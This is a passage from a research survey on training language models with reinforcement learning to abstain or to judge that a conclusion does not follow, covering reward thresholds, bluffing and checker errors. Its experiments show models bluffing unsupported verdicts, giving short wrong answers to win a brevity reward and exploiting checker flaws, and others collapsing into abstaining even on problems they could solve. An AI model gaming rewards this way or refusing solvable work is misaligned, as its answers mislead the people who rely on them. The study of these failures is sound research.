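| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model became more cautious as the threshold rose, but it did not abstain on everything. Che and colleagues suggest that the retrieved documents gave answering a positive average reward, so their first condition did not hold. The starting model was right slightly more often than wrong. But without documents it was wrong more often than right, and after training it still answered more than half of the questions. Other details must matter too, since Gao and colleagues saw a model abstain on everything with the same reward and a small batch.

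Mohamadi and colleagues' method, *reinforced hesitation*, varies the penalty for errors, λ. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles in which the model has to work out from islanders' statements which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. With λ = 1, it solved 77.5% of the puzzles, abstained on 19.5%, and got about 3% wrong, compared with about 15% wrong when there was no penalty for errors. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything.

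With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but on only about 10% by step 300, while still abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones. It could recover because it still attempted some easy puzzles. If each response has a 97% chance of being an abstention, about 22% of groups of eight contain at least one attempt, and a correct attempt receives a much higher reward than the other responses in its group. At 99.9%, fewer than 1% of groups would contain any attempt.

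The temporary excess may partly reflect the response limit of 4,096 tokens. A response that exceeded the limit lost λ/2 points, or 5 points when λ = 10, and the untrained model ran past it on about a quarter of the easy puzzles and 90% of the hard ones. Saying "I don't know" early avoided that penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues did not separate the effect of this penalty from that of the penalty for wrong answers.

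Gao and colleagues instead make the reward for abstaining depend on the other answers in the group. Abstaining scores +1 if no sampled answer is correct and −1, the same as an error, if any is. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which scores abstaining no better than an error. The second stage uses the new reward for every question. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7%, and its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 42.7%. The reward of +1, 0 or −1 reduced its accuracy to 34.9%.

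Both parts of the first stage mattered. With only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. With only the new reward, its final accuracy was 36.0%. The design also lacks a fixed penalty for errors. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of containing a correct one, and training then penalises abstaining even though the model usually gets that question wrong.

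### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, so it always gets feedback on whether it was right. The developer withholds answers below a confidence threshold only once the model is in use.

*Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), works in a similar way. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the model's reported confidence. A wrong answer gets −0.81 if the reported confidence is 0.9 and −0.01 if it is 0.1. The expected reward is highest when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right.

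Che and colleagues argue that correctness should have more weight than it does in RLCR. If the reward depended only on how closely confidence matched correctness, a model that was right 30% of the time and reported a confidence of 0.3 would have an expected squared error of 0.21. It could reduce this error to 0 by always answering wrongly and reporting 0. RLCR removes this incentive by weighting correctness and confidence error equally, but the reward for improving vanishes as accuracy and confidence approach zero. Doubling the weight of correctness avoids this. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions answered after applying the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. But they read the confidence from the model's activations with a probe, so they did not test whether the model could report it in words.

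Two comparisons favour directly training the model to abstain. GracefulRL solved more mathematics problems than RLCR at the same error rate. RLCR's accuracy on AIME also fell after about 400 steps, even as its confidence became more accurate. Mohamadi and colleagues compared reinforced hesitation with an RLCR-style model on hard problems from the MATH benchmark, using Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows the percentage correct, then the percentage wrong.

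| λ | Threshold | Reinforced hesitation | RLCR with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 / 11.4 | 88.7 / 11.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6 / 6.3 | 87.3 / 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8 / 6.1 | 80.9 / 5.8 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8 / 5.2 | 80.9 / 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 / 2.8 | 42.7 / 2.6 |

Reinforced hesitation did much better at λ = 10, but it needs a separately trained model for each penalty, whereas a single RLCR model covers every threshold. The comparison is consistent with the collapse law, because a model that solves nearly 90% of the problems still gains points on average by answering everything at λ = 5. Confidence reports have a clearer advantage when a model starts with low accuracy and rewarding abstention directly is likely to teach it to abstain on everything.

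### What carries over to problems with no answer

Nearly all of these experiments use problems that have an answer, so abstaining is only the second-best response. When a conclusion cannot be derived, answering "does not follow" earns as much as solving a problem, which can make a model more likely to learn to abstain on everything.

Whether always abstaining earns more reward than always answering depends on the share of problems that are unanswerable, *u*, and the model's success rate when it attempts the answerable ones, *s*. If only correct responses earn a point, and abstaining is the correct response to an unanswerable problem, then always abstaining earns *u* on average and always answering earns (1 − *u*)*s*. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of problem apart therefore does better by abstaining on everything whenever *s* is below *u*/(1 − *u*).

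When 10% of the problems are unanswerable, as in Song and colleagues' main experiment, this break-even point is 11%. Their trained 7-billion-parameter instruction model solved at least 19% of the problems in every solvable test set. When half are unanswerable, as in GraphLA, the break-even point is 100%, and Liu and colleagues' models started below 1%. Song and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture that was half unanswerable, and it did not collapse into abstaining on everything, presumably because it could already distinguish many of the unanswerable problems.

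Chow's rule does not separate a problem with no answer from one the model cannot solve. Among 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, 59% cited time or effort, and only 14% described an impasse in the reasoning. If a model gave up on an underivable conclusion because the problem was taking too long, it would earn the same reward for "I don't know" as if it had correctly judged that the conclusion could not be drawn.

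A logic task can avoid this by offering "follows", "does not follow" and "I can't tell", much as Peng and colleagues' two tags do. The first two are verdicts that can be right or wrong, and Chow's rule applies only to the choice between a verdict and "I can't tell". This would also work with confidence reports. A model that is 60% sure that a conclusion does not follow would give that verdict during training, but with a threshold of 0.8 its users would see "I can't tell".

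## When does training favour an unsupported claim over showing that nothing follows?

Rewarding a model for abstaining can make it abstain on every problem. If the reward instead favours claiming that a conclusion follows, even without a valid proof, training can teach the model to make that claim about every problem, although it judged nearly all of them correctly at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov derived a formula that predicts when this will happen. It compares the reward for an unsupported claim with the reward for a valid certificate multiplied by the model's success rate at producing one.

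### A reward that pays for bluffing

The problems are Datalog twins like those with p1 to p6. The model supports an answer of "derivable" with a proof and an answer of "underivable" with the closure, which is the list of everything derivable. The rewards are as follows.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Derivable" with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Derivable" without a valid proof | *b* (0.6) |
| "Underivable" with a valid closure | *r* (varied between runs) |
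| "Underivable" without a valid closure | 0 |

An underivable goal has no valid proof, so answering "derivable" is a bluff, which always earns 0.6. Answering "underivable" is the honest verdict, and this verdict together with its closure is called an *attempt*. An attempt earns *r* only if the closure is right.

Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately reward bluffs. Datalog does not require them to, because both verdicts have certificates. When they set *b* to 0 and *r* to 1, their models gave the honest verdict on 90% to 99.5% of underivable problems throughout training. But when a model judges computer programs, only the verdict "buggy" has a certificate. A developer who wants a model to recognise correct programs has to reward the verdict "correct" without proof, and so also rewards it for buggy programs that the tests miss. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two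 public collections of coding tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Rewarding bluffs in Datalog reproduces this situation with a checker that makes no mistakes.

The checker receives the verdict and the certificate but not the correct verdict, so it must give a failed proof of a derivable goal the same reward as a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov prove that, as long as valid certificates earn more than invalid ones, such a reward can favour bluffing with only one of the two verdicts. It can favour bluffing "derivable" only if an unproved "derivable" earns more than an unproved "underivable", and bluffing "underivable" only if the reverse is true.

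### The break-even ratio

Suppose GRPO samples *n* answers to an underivable problem, of which *k* are bluffs and the rest are attempts. Each bluff earns *b*. Each attempt earns *r* with probability *p*, so it earns *pr* on average. The expected mean reward of the group is (*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*)/*n*, and subtracting it gives the expected advantages:

- Each bluff has ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) · (*b* − *pr*).
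- Each attempt has (*k*/*n*) · (*pr* − *b*).

Both fractions are positive when the group contains both kinds of answer, so training favours attempts when *pr*/*b* is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. This is Chow's rule with the roles reversed, since the honest option is now the risky one.

In one set of runs, *p* was 0.77, *b* was 0.6 and *r* was 0.737. A valid closure earned more than a bluff, but 23% of attempts failed, so an attempt earned 0.567 on average, 0.95 times as much as a bluff. In a group with two bluffs and six attempts, each bluff has an expected advantage of +0.024 and each attempt has −0.008. These advantages are small compared with the effect of chance. If five of the six attempts succeed, the group's mean is 0.611 and training discourages the bluffs. If four succeed, the mean is 0.519 and training encourages them. The slight bias towards bluffing matters only because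 it accumulates over thousands of groups. Raising *r* to 0.78 would remove it.

If a valid certificate and a bluff earn the same amount, the ratio equals *p*, and training favours bluffing unless the model never fails. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) independently proved a version of this case. They analysed a simplified model that can pursue either of two equally weighted rewards, such as correctness and brevity. The average GRPO update eventually moves the model to whichever reward it obtains more reliably, even if it initially prefers the other. In one of their experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on both rewards was asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. It answered only "1", which is short but wrong, as the remainder is 4.

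### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov measured *p* before reinforcement learning, then trained copies of each model at ratios above and below 1. They counted a run as surviving if the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of held-out underivable problems at the last evaluation, as collapsed if it did so on at most 20%, and as undecided otherwise.

Four of the seven conditions use Qwen2.5-3B on Datalog, with proofs two or three levels deep. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to write proofs and closures. Two of these conditions also included *sharpening*, a phase of reinforcement learning that raised *p* by rewarding only valid certificates.

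In two more conditions, code models judge short Python functions, half of which contain one deliberate error. A model always earns 0.3 for answering "correct", and earns *r* for answering "buggy" if it supplies an input on which the function fails.

The last condition uses school mathematics problems from GSM8K and a penalty of λ for wrong answers. The model gets the sure payoff for answering "I don't know", so collapse means abstaining on problems it can solve. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and gives *b* = λ and *r* = 1 + λ. The ratio is therefore 1 when λ = *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 2.34 for this model.

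The table gives the values of *pr*/*b* closest to the threshold for two outcomes, every run collapsing and every run surviving. The number of seeds (runs that differ only in their random choices) is in brackets.

| Condition | *p* | All collapsed | All survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 (2) | 0.95 (4) |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 (1) | 1.10 (1) |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 (1) | 1.07 (2) |
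| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 (3) |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 (2) | 0.94 (1) |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, and the formula has no constants fitted to these results. The same rewards also had different effects on models with different success rates. With *b* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.831, the ratio was 1.07 for the depth-2 model, which gave the honest verdict on 94% and 96% of underivable problems by the end of two runs. The ratio was 0.92 for the depth-3 model, which gave the honest verdict on between 20% and 47% of these problems by the end of three runs.

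The evidence is weaker for code, where the threshold could be anywhere between 0.95 and 2.00. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that Qwen2.5-Coder called buggy fell from 66% to 1% or less between steps 20 and 60, then rose to 39% at step 100. If training had stopped at step 60, this run would have counted as a collapse above the threshold. A ratio above 1 may therefore ensure only that a model eventually recovers.

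In mathematics, a penalty of four times the break-even value made the model abstain on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With a penalty 25% above break-even (a ratio of 0.94), it still answered 94% of them. This run and the depth-2 Datalog runs at a ratio of 0.95 survived even though bluffing initially had the higher expected reward.

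### How a checker can rescue a run

The calculation treats the success rate *p* as fixed, but training with a checker raises it by reinforcing valid closures. A run that starts just below the threshold can recover if *p* rises enough before the model stops making attempts, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a race.

To test the explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery in some runs. The lottery gave a reward of *r* for answering "underivable" with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not the closure was valid. Both rewards therefore had the same expected value at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement. The table shows the percentage of underivable problems judged correctly at the end of each run.

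| Model | *pr*/*b* | Checker | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 | 0.80 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Depth 2 | 0.93 | 76, 35 | 0 |
| Depth 2 | 0.95 | 85, 68, 78, 83 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Depth 2 | 1.07 | 94, 96 | 87 |
| Depth 3 | 0.92 | 20, 47, 36 | 0, 0, 0 |

When the ratio started at 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered and all four with the lottery collapsed. Because the initial payoffs were the same, this is strong evidence that the improvement in success rate made the difference. With the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.86 or 0.87, which raised the ratio to 1.06 or 1.07.

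A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only easy problems. To check for this, Bottman and Oblomkov measured how often the starting model produced valid closures for the same problems. By the end of training, attempts succeeded about 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's average. Only about 1 point came from choosing easier problems, and the other 11 came from better closures.

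The recoveries were uneven. One run at 0.95 fell to 6% honest verdicts at step 80 and was back at 81% by step 120. Another rose from 42% at step 140 to 83% at step 160, when training ended. So whether a run counts as surviving can depend on when the researchers stop it.

Bottman and Oblomkov also built a simulation of the race and fitted it to runs at other ratios. For the depth-2 model, it predicts that the outcome is uncertain only at ratios between about 0.92 and 0.95. Before the depth-3 runs at 0.92 finished, they recorded a forecast that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker survived, and all three lottery runs collapsed.

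This was an undemanding test, because the forecast gave a 66% to 88% chance that no checked run would survive. The simulation also underestimated how quickly the lottery runs would collapse. Its two versions predicted medians of 25% and 11% honest verdicts at step 40, but the actual figures were between 1% and 3%. It correctly predicted that the checked runs would stay above the lottery runs, as they did from step 60 onwards.

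### Why honest verdicts decline at first

In the depth-2 runs with ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honest verdicts first fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to between 94% and 98%. The ratio alone therefore doesn't determine every step. If it did, honest verdicts would become more common from the start whenever the ratio was above 1.

The simple calculation leaves out the derivable problems. Because "derivable" is the right verdict for these, training on them makes the model more likely to give that verdict. In the depth-2 model, the effect is just as strong on the underivable problems.

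For honest verdicts to become more common, the payoff from attempts must therefore exceed the payoff from bluffs by enough to outweigh the pull from the derivable problems. The full condition is

*p̃* · *r*/*b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *s* · (*W*ₒ · *c*)/(*W*ₜ · *b*).

- *p̃* is the success rate, weighted towards underivable problems to which the model still gives both verdicts.
- *W*ₜ is the sum of *h*(1 − *h*) over the underivable problems, where *h* is the probability that the model answers "underivable". A problem adds 0.25 if the model is evenly split and nothing if it always gives the same verdict.
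- *W*ₒ is the same sum over the derivable problems.
- *c* is how much more "derivable" earns than "underivable", on average, when the goal is derivable.
- *s* is how far an update on a derivable problem moves the verdict on an underivable one, relative to an update on another underivable problem.

The condition comes from adding up the pushes from all the groups. For one problem, the expected push towards "underivable" is (*n* − 1) · *h*(1 − *h*) times the difference between the two verdicts' expected rewards. That difference is *pr* − *b* if the goal is underivable, with *p* taken as that problem's success rate, and −*c* on average if it is derivable. Multiplying the derivable part by *s* and adding everything up gives a total push proportional to *W*ₜ(*p̃r* − *b*) − *s* · *W*ₒ · *c*. Honest verdicts become more common when the total is positive, and dividing by *W*ₜ · *b* gives the condition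 above.

For the depth-2 model before training, *s* is 1.03, *W*ₒ/*W*ₜ is 1.57, *c* is about 1 and *b* is 0.6. So κ is about 2.7, and the ratio would have to exceed 3.7 for honest verdicts to rise from the first step. No run had a ratio above 3.0. But the model soon answered "derivable" on nearly every attempt at a derivable problem, so groups of attempts at those problems no longer produced a push. In the five runs that Bottman and Oblomkov followed in detail, 1 + κ fell to *p̃* · *r*/*b* after 11 to 18 steps.

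Honest verdicts began to recover only at steps 29 to 34. Part of the delay comes from Adam, the algorithm that applies the updates, because it follows a running average of recent updates, so the early ones still affect later steps. Including this average moves the predicted turning point to steps 22 to 30, which is still slightly too early.

The simple ratio therefore predicts where a run ends, and the full condition predicts how it begins. If the ratio is between 1 and 1 + κ, honest verdicts first decline and then recover, provided that the model still makes some attempts once κ has fallen.

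The decline was much steeper on code, where 1 + κ corresponds to a ratio of about 2.1 for both models. To test the cause, Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-Coder at 1.25 on buggy programs alone, which makes κ zero. After ten steps, it labelled 92% of held-out buggy programs as buggy, compared with 26% when training included correct programs, but by step 30 it also labelled every correct program as buggy. This was a single run, but it matches the prediction that the correct programs cause the initial decline and also keep the model from labelling everything as buggy.

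### When the honest verdict earns too much

The simple ratio suggests that a higher reward for honest verdicts can only help. But spillover works in both directions, and rewarding "buggy" too generously can make a model reject correct programs. The theory predicts that this begins when

*p̃* · *r*/*b* > 1 + (*W*ₒ · *c*)/(*s*′ · *W*ₜ · *b*),

where *s*′ is the strength of the spillover from buggy programs to correct ones. For the two code models, the limit is a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2.

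The table shows the percentage of buggy programs that each model classified as buggy and the percentage of correct programs that it classified as correct. The last column is the average of the two, which equals overall accuracy because the test has 337 programs of each kind.

| Model and ratio | Buggy | Correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, before training | 66 | 80 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 68 |
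| Qwen2.5-Coder, 2 | 74 | 79 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 | 93 | 45 | 69 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, before training | 65 | 74 | 69.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 1.25 | 49 | 94 | 71.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 1.6 | 58 | 86 | 72 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 2 | 66 | 78 | 72 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 | 87 | 52 | 69.5 |

At a ratio of 3, the models still called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct after 100 steps. This ratio would have looked best on the buggy programs alone, but it left Qwen2.5-Coder less accurate overall than before training.

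On average, no ratio improved accuracy by more than 3.5 points. The reward mainly changed how often the models said "buggy" and did little to help them tell the two kinds of program apart. They did, however, become somewhat better at finding inputs that expose a bug. At a ratio of 2, Qwen2.5-Coder's success rate rose from 73% to 80%, and Phi's from 71% to 77%.

These results fit the predicted limit but do not locate it precisely, because no run had a ratio between 2 and 3. On Datalog, the estimated limit for the depth-2 model is about 4, higher than any ratio in the experiments. The model correctly judged 100% of derivable problems at a ratio of 1.07 and 98% at 3.0.

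### Paying generously, then cutting the reward

The threshold depends on the model's current success rate, so a model that has improved can stay honest under a smaller reward. Bottman and Oblomkov propose first training with the checker at a high ratio. The developer then cuts the reward to the intended level once the model's success rate is high enough for the ratio to exceed 1 at that level. By then, the derivable problems also have little influence on training, so the model should avoid the initial decline.

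They tested this on the depth-3 model with *b* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.831, where its ratio was 0.92. Sharpening for 200 steps raised the model's success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, which raised the ratio to 1.07 at the same rewards. In three runs of 160 further steps, the sharpened model gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of underivable problems at every evaluation and ended between 78% and 82%. When the original model trained with these rewards from the start, its rate of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15% by step 40 and ended between 20% and 47%.

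The comparison favours the schedule in one respect, because the sharpened model trained for 360 steps in total and the other for only 160. The models trained without the schedule ended with success rates of 0.76 to 0.78, which would have put them above the threshold, so they might have continued to recover with more training. All three scheduled runs started from the same sharpened model, so they do not show how much the result depends on the first phase.

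In a single depth-2 run, the model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0 before the reward was cut. At the original success rate, the cut would have lowered the ratio to 0.95, but the success rate had improved during those steps, so the ratio fell only to 1.06. The share of honest verdicts stayed between 89% and 99%. When the first phase used the lottery, the success rate did not improve and the ratio after the cut was 0.93. The share of honest verdicts fell to 29%, then recovered to 83% once the checker was in use. Waiting until the ratio exceeds 1 may therefore be more cautious than necessary.

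The schedule is not needed on Datalog, where a developer can keep rewarding only valid certificates. It would be more useful for tasks such as code, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not test it there. It would also be harder to apply to code, since a ratio of 3 made both code models reject correct programs. Rewarding only valid certificates, as in sharpening, would leave the models with no incentive to call any program correct.

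### Comparison with noisy checkers

Paying for a bluff has the same effect as a checker that always accepts one kind of wrong answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed checkers that make random errors. They define *J* as the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In a simplified model of GRPO, the share of wrong answers, *w*, changes at the rate

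−η · (*J*/σ) · *w*²(1 − *w*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out, and if it is negative, they take over. At zero, training has no consistent effect.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly changing some of the rewards. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

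| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results support the predicted change of direction at zero. Rad and colleagues also predict that when *J* is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy. The experiment could not confirm this, because accuracy still differed between the noise levels when training ended after 1,410 steps.

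The threshold for bluffing can be derived the same way. On an underivable problem, the attempt is the good answer, which the checker accepts with probability *p*, and the bluff is the bad answer, which it always accepts. If both earned the same reward, *J* would be *p* − 1, which is negative for any model that sometimes fails. If the rewards are instead *r* for an accepted attempt and *b* for a bluff, *J* becomes *pr* − *b*, which is positive when *pr* > *b*.

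The law also explains why the lottery did not improve the model's closures. In the depth-2 runs, the lottery rewarded 77.2% of the valid closures and 77.3% of the invalid ones, so *J* was practically zero among attempts. Rad and colleagues kept the error rates fixed in their experiments and left changing rates to future work. The rates do change in the race, because the checker accepts more of the honest attempts as the model improves.

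Under real tests, a wrong program does not necessarily earn reward as reliably as a bluff does. It passes only if the tests miss its bug, whereas the verdict "correct" earns its reward every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on tasks from MBPP, which also supplied Bottman and Oblomkov's programs. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 extra tests per task. Nearly half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones contained real bugs. Yet such programs did not become more common over 400 steps, and the two sets of runs ended only 0.2 percentage points apart on new tasks. This also fits the sign law if the original tests still accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones.

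Errors that a model can learn to exploit are more dangerous. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), the share of answers that an imperfect checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that the checker's initial error rate may not predict such failures. They trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound reasoning, and their accuracy levelled off lower than with a perfect checker. When it was "python", they wrote code with an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. In another test, the checker accepted wrong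 answers that were close to the right one. Accepting them on only one side of the right answer gave a lower initial error rate than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results.

By contrast, a developer can calculate the threshold for the bluff by measuring *p* before training. No other measurement is needed because the reward is fixed and always available to the model.

### What could move the threshold

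The calculation leaves out standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and that division can change which answers training favours overall. Suppose *b* is 0.60 and *r* is 0.62, and a group contains one bluff and seven valid attempts. The bluff's advantage is −0.0175 before division and −2.65 afterwards. Division therefore gives groups like this much more influence on training, and they push the model towards honesty whenever *r* is above *b*.

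Bottman and Oblomkov used the depth-2 model's success rates on individual problems to calculate that the division would move the threshold to *r* = *b*, where *pr*/*b* is 0.77, but they did not train any models with the division. The size of the shift depends on group size and on how much success rates vary between problems, so two training sets with the same average *p* could have different thresholds. The simple threshold therefore needs a similar correction for training that includes the division, such as Liu and colleagues' experiments.

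The experiments also cover a narrow range of models and training lengths, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters trained for 30 to 200 steps. All the Datalog results come from one 3-billion-parameter model, and many of the ratios, including all those for code, have only one seed.

The theory also assumes that the model chooses its verdict once, at the start of the answer. For models that reason first, the comparison of *pr* with *b* should still apply, because it depends only on the rewards. But if the spillover is weaker in these models, that would change the size of the initial decline and the point at which increasing the reward for honesty becomes harmful.

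## Does a correct "it does not follow" reflect recognition that it does not follow?

After GRPO, Liu and colleagues' models got about half of the GraphLA problems right by answering "Unknown" to every one. A model may also give the wrong verdict even though its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, distinguish derivable from underivable goals. Researchers have therefore examined first the reasons models give for their verdicts and then their activations.

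### What can prove that nothing follows

A certificate is the most demanding kind of reason. A closure, like the one that proves p4 underivable in the Datalog twin, is conclusive only when every premise is a fact or a simple if-then rule. Otherwise, the certificate is an assignment of true and false to the basic statements that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. For example, suppose that Ann or Ben has the key, and that the door is open if Ann has it. It does not follow that the door is open, because both premises would be true if Ben had the key, Ann did not, and the door was shut.

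With the added rule that the door is open if Ben has the key, the conclusion follows, because one of them has it. But the premises don't establish which one, so a model that only applied rules to known facts could use neither rule and would wrongly report that nothing follows. In propositional logic, which combines whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", a counterexample assignment exists whenever a conclusion does not follow. Finding one can be slow, even though checking it is quick, because 20 statements have over a million possible assignments.

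First-order logic adds "every" and "some", and a conclusion that does not follow no longer always has a certificate. Suppose that everything is larger than something, and that if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. Does it follow that something is larger than itself? In any finite collection it does, because a chain of ever smaller things must return to one already on it. The integers are a counterexample, but a search through finite cases would never find it.

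No general method can certify every correct answer of "does not follow" in first-order logic. Kurt Gödel proved that every conclusion that does follow has a proof. If every conclusion that does not follow also had a certificate that a program could check, a computer could search for both at once and always determine whether a conclusion follows. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. A reward given only for certificates would therefore leave some correct answers of "does not follow" unrewarded.

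Even where certificates exist, a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct certificate. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov's depth-2 model gave the right verdict on 99% of underivable problems, but only 77% of its closures were valid. For the depth-3 model, the figures were 94% and 66%. These models state the verdict before writing the closure, so they do not reach the verdict by writing out the closure. The invalid closures could be slips in a long list, or the models could be reaching their verdicts without a full derivation.

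### Rewarding an explanation

Most problems in ordinary language have no certificate, so a judge has to assess the model's explanation. Liang and colleagues use a reward that gives 0.3 points for "I don't know" and 0.7 more for the right reason. One of their problems describes a positive number x for which cos(arctan x) = x and asks for x² + y, but doesn't define y. The model must point out that y is undefined to earn the 0.7 points. During training, a judge model with 3 billion parameters compared each explanation with a reference that DeepSeek-V3 had written. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the answers in the final test of about 2,900 questions.

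The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B in per cent. The last column gives the share of all unanswerable questions on which the model abstained for the right reason.

| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| None, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
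| SFT only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Both, no reward for the reason | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
| Both, full reward | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

Reinforcement learning alone taught the model to abstain on 65.1% of the unanswerable questions, but it gave the right reason for only about one in eight of those abstentions. It abstained on just 12.5% of the answerable questions, so it was not abstaining blindly. It may have recognised many of the gaps without having learned to describe them. The untrained model's result supports this reading, because with five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, it gave the right reason for three quarters of its abstentions.

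Most of the model's ability to explain its abstentions came from SFT. The reward for explanations raised the share of abstentions with the right reason only from 78% to 81%. Without SFT, the model probably wrote too few correct explanations for GRPO to reinforce.

A model could also earn those points without much understanding. Song and colleagues produced the training questions by breaking problems in five ways, which leave typical traces, such as a letter that appears only in the question. Naming that letter is a correct explanation but requires no deduction. The judge can also reject a correct explanation. In the twin problem, p4 would follow if p6 were a fact, or if p3 implied p4. If the reference gives only one of these, a model that gives the other would lose points.

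### Asking for the missing premise

*Pause or Fabricate?* tests the explanation indirectly with a method called *Grounded Reasoning via Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (GRIL). The researchers delete a sentence containing a number from a mathematics problem. If the model answers "insufficient information", it receives the deleted sentence and can then solve the problem. The reward weights detecting the gap at 0.3 and the correct final answer at 0.7. The detection reward halves with each earlier turn in which the model does something else, and asking for information on a complete problem incurs a penalty.

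After GRIL training, Qwen2.5-3B detected 88.0% of the gaps in altered GSM8K problems, up from 28.0%, and eventually solved 73.5% of the problems, up from 20.6%. After SFT on the same data, it detected slightly more gaps, 90.3%, but solved only 62.7% of the problems. On a test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems, the GRIL model detected 88.6% of the gaps, and 98.1% of its requests for information were justified. These figures imply false alarms on about 2% of the complete problems.

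The reward depends on whether the model writes "insufficient information", not on whether it identifies what is missing. The paper acknowledges that it does not directly measure the quality of the models' requests for help. Every deleted sentence contained a number, so a model could ask for help whenever a quantity lacked a value, without working out whether the answer depends on that quantity. The models also got better at detecting missing information in altered questions about general knowledge and common sense, so they learned more than a trick for arithmetic, but those questions had sentences deleted in the same way.

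Solving a problem after noticing its gap is some evidence of understanding. In a separate test, the researchers supplied the missing sentence whether or not the model had noticed the gap. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 37.3% of the problems where it had noticed the gap and 36.9% of those where it had not, so noticing was unrelated to whether it could use the sentence. After training, the figures were 66.9% and 48.2%. The model may have begun to notice gaps because it understood what the solution needed, or it may have noticed them more often in easier problems.

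### Checking each step with a solver

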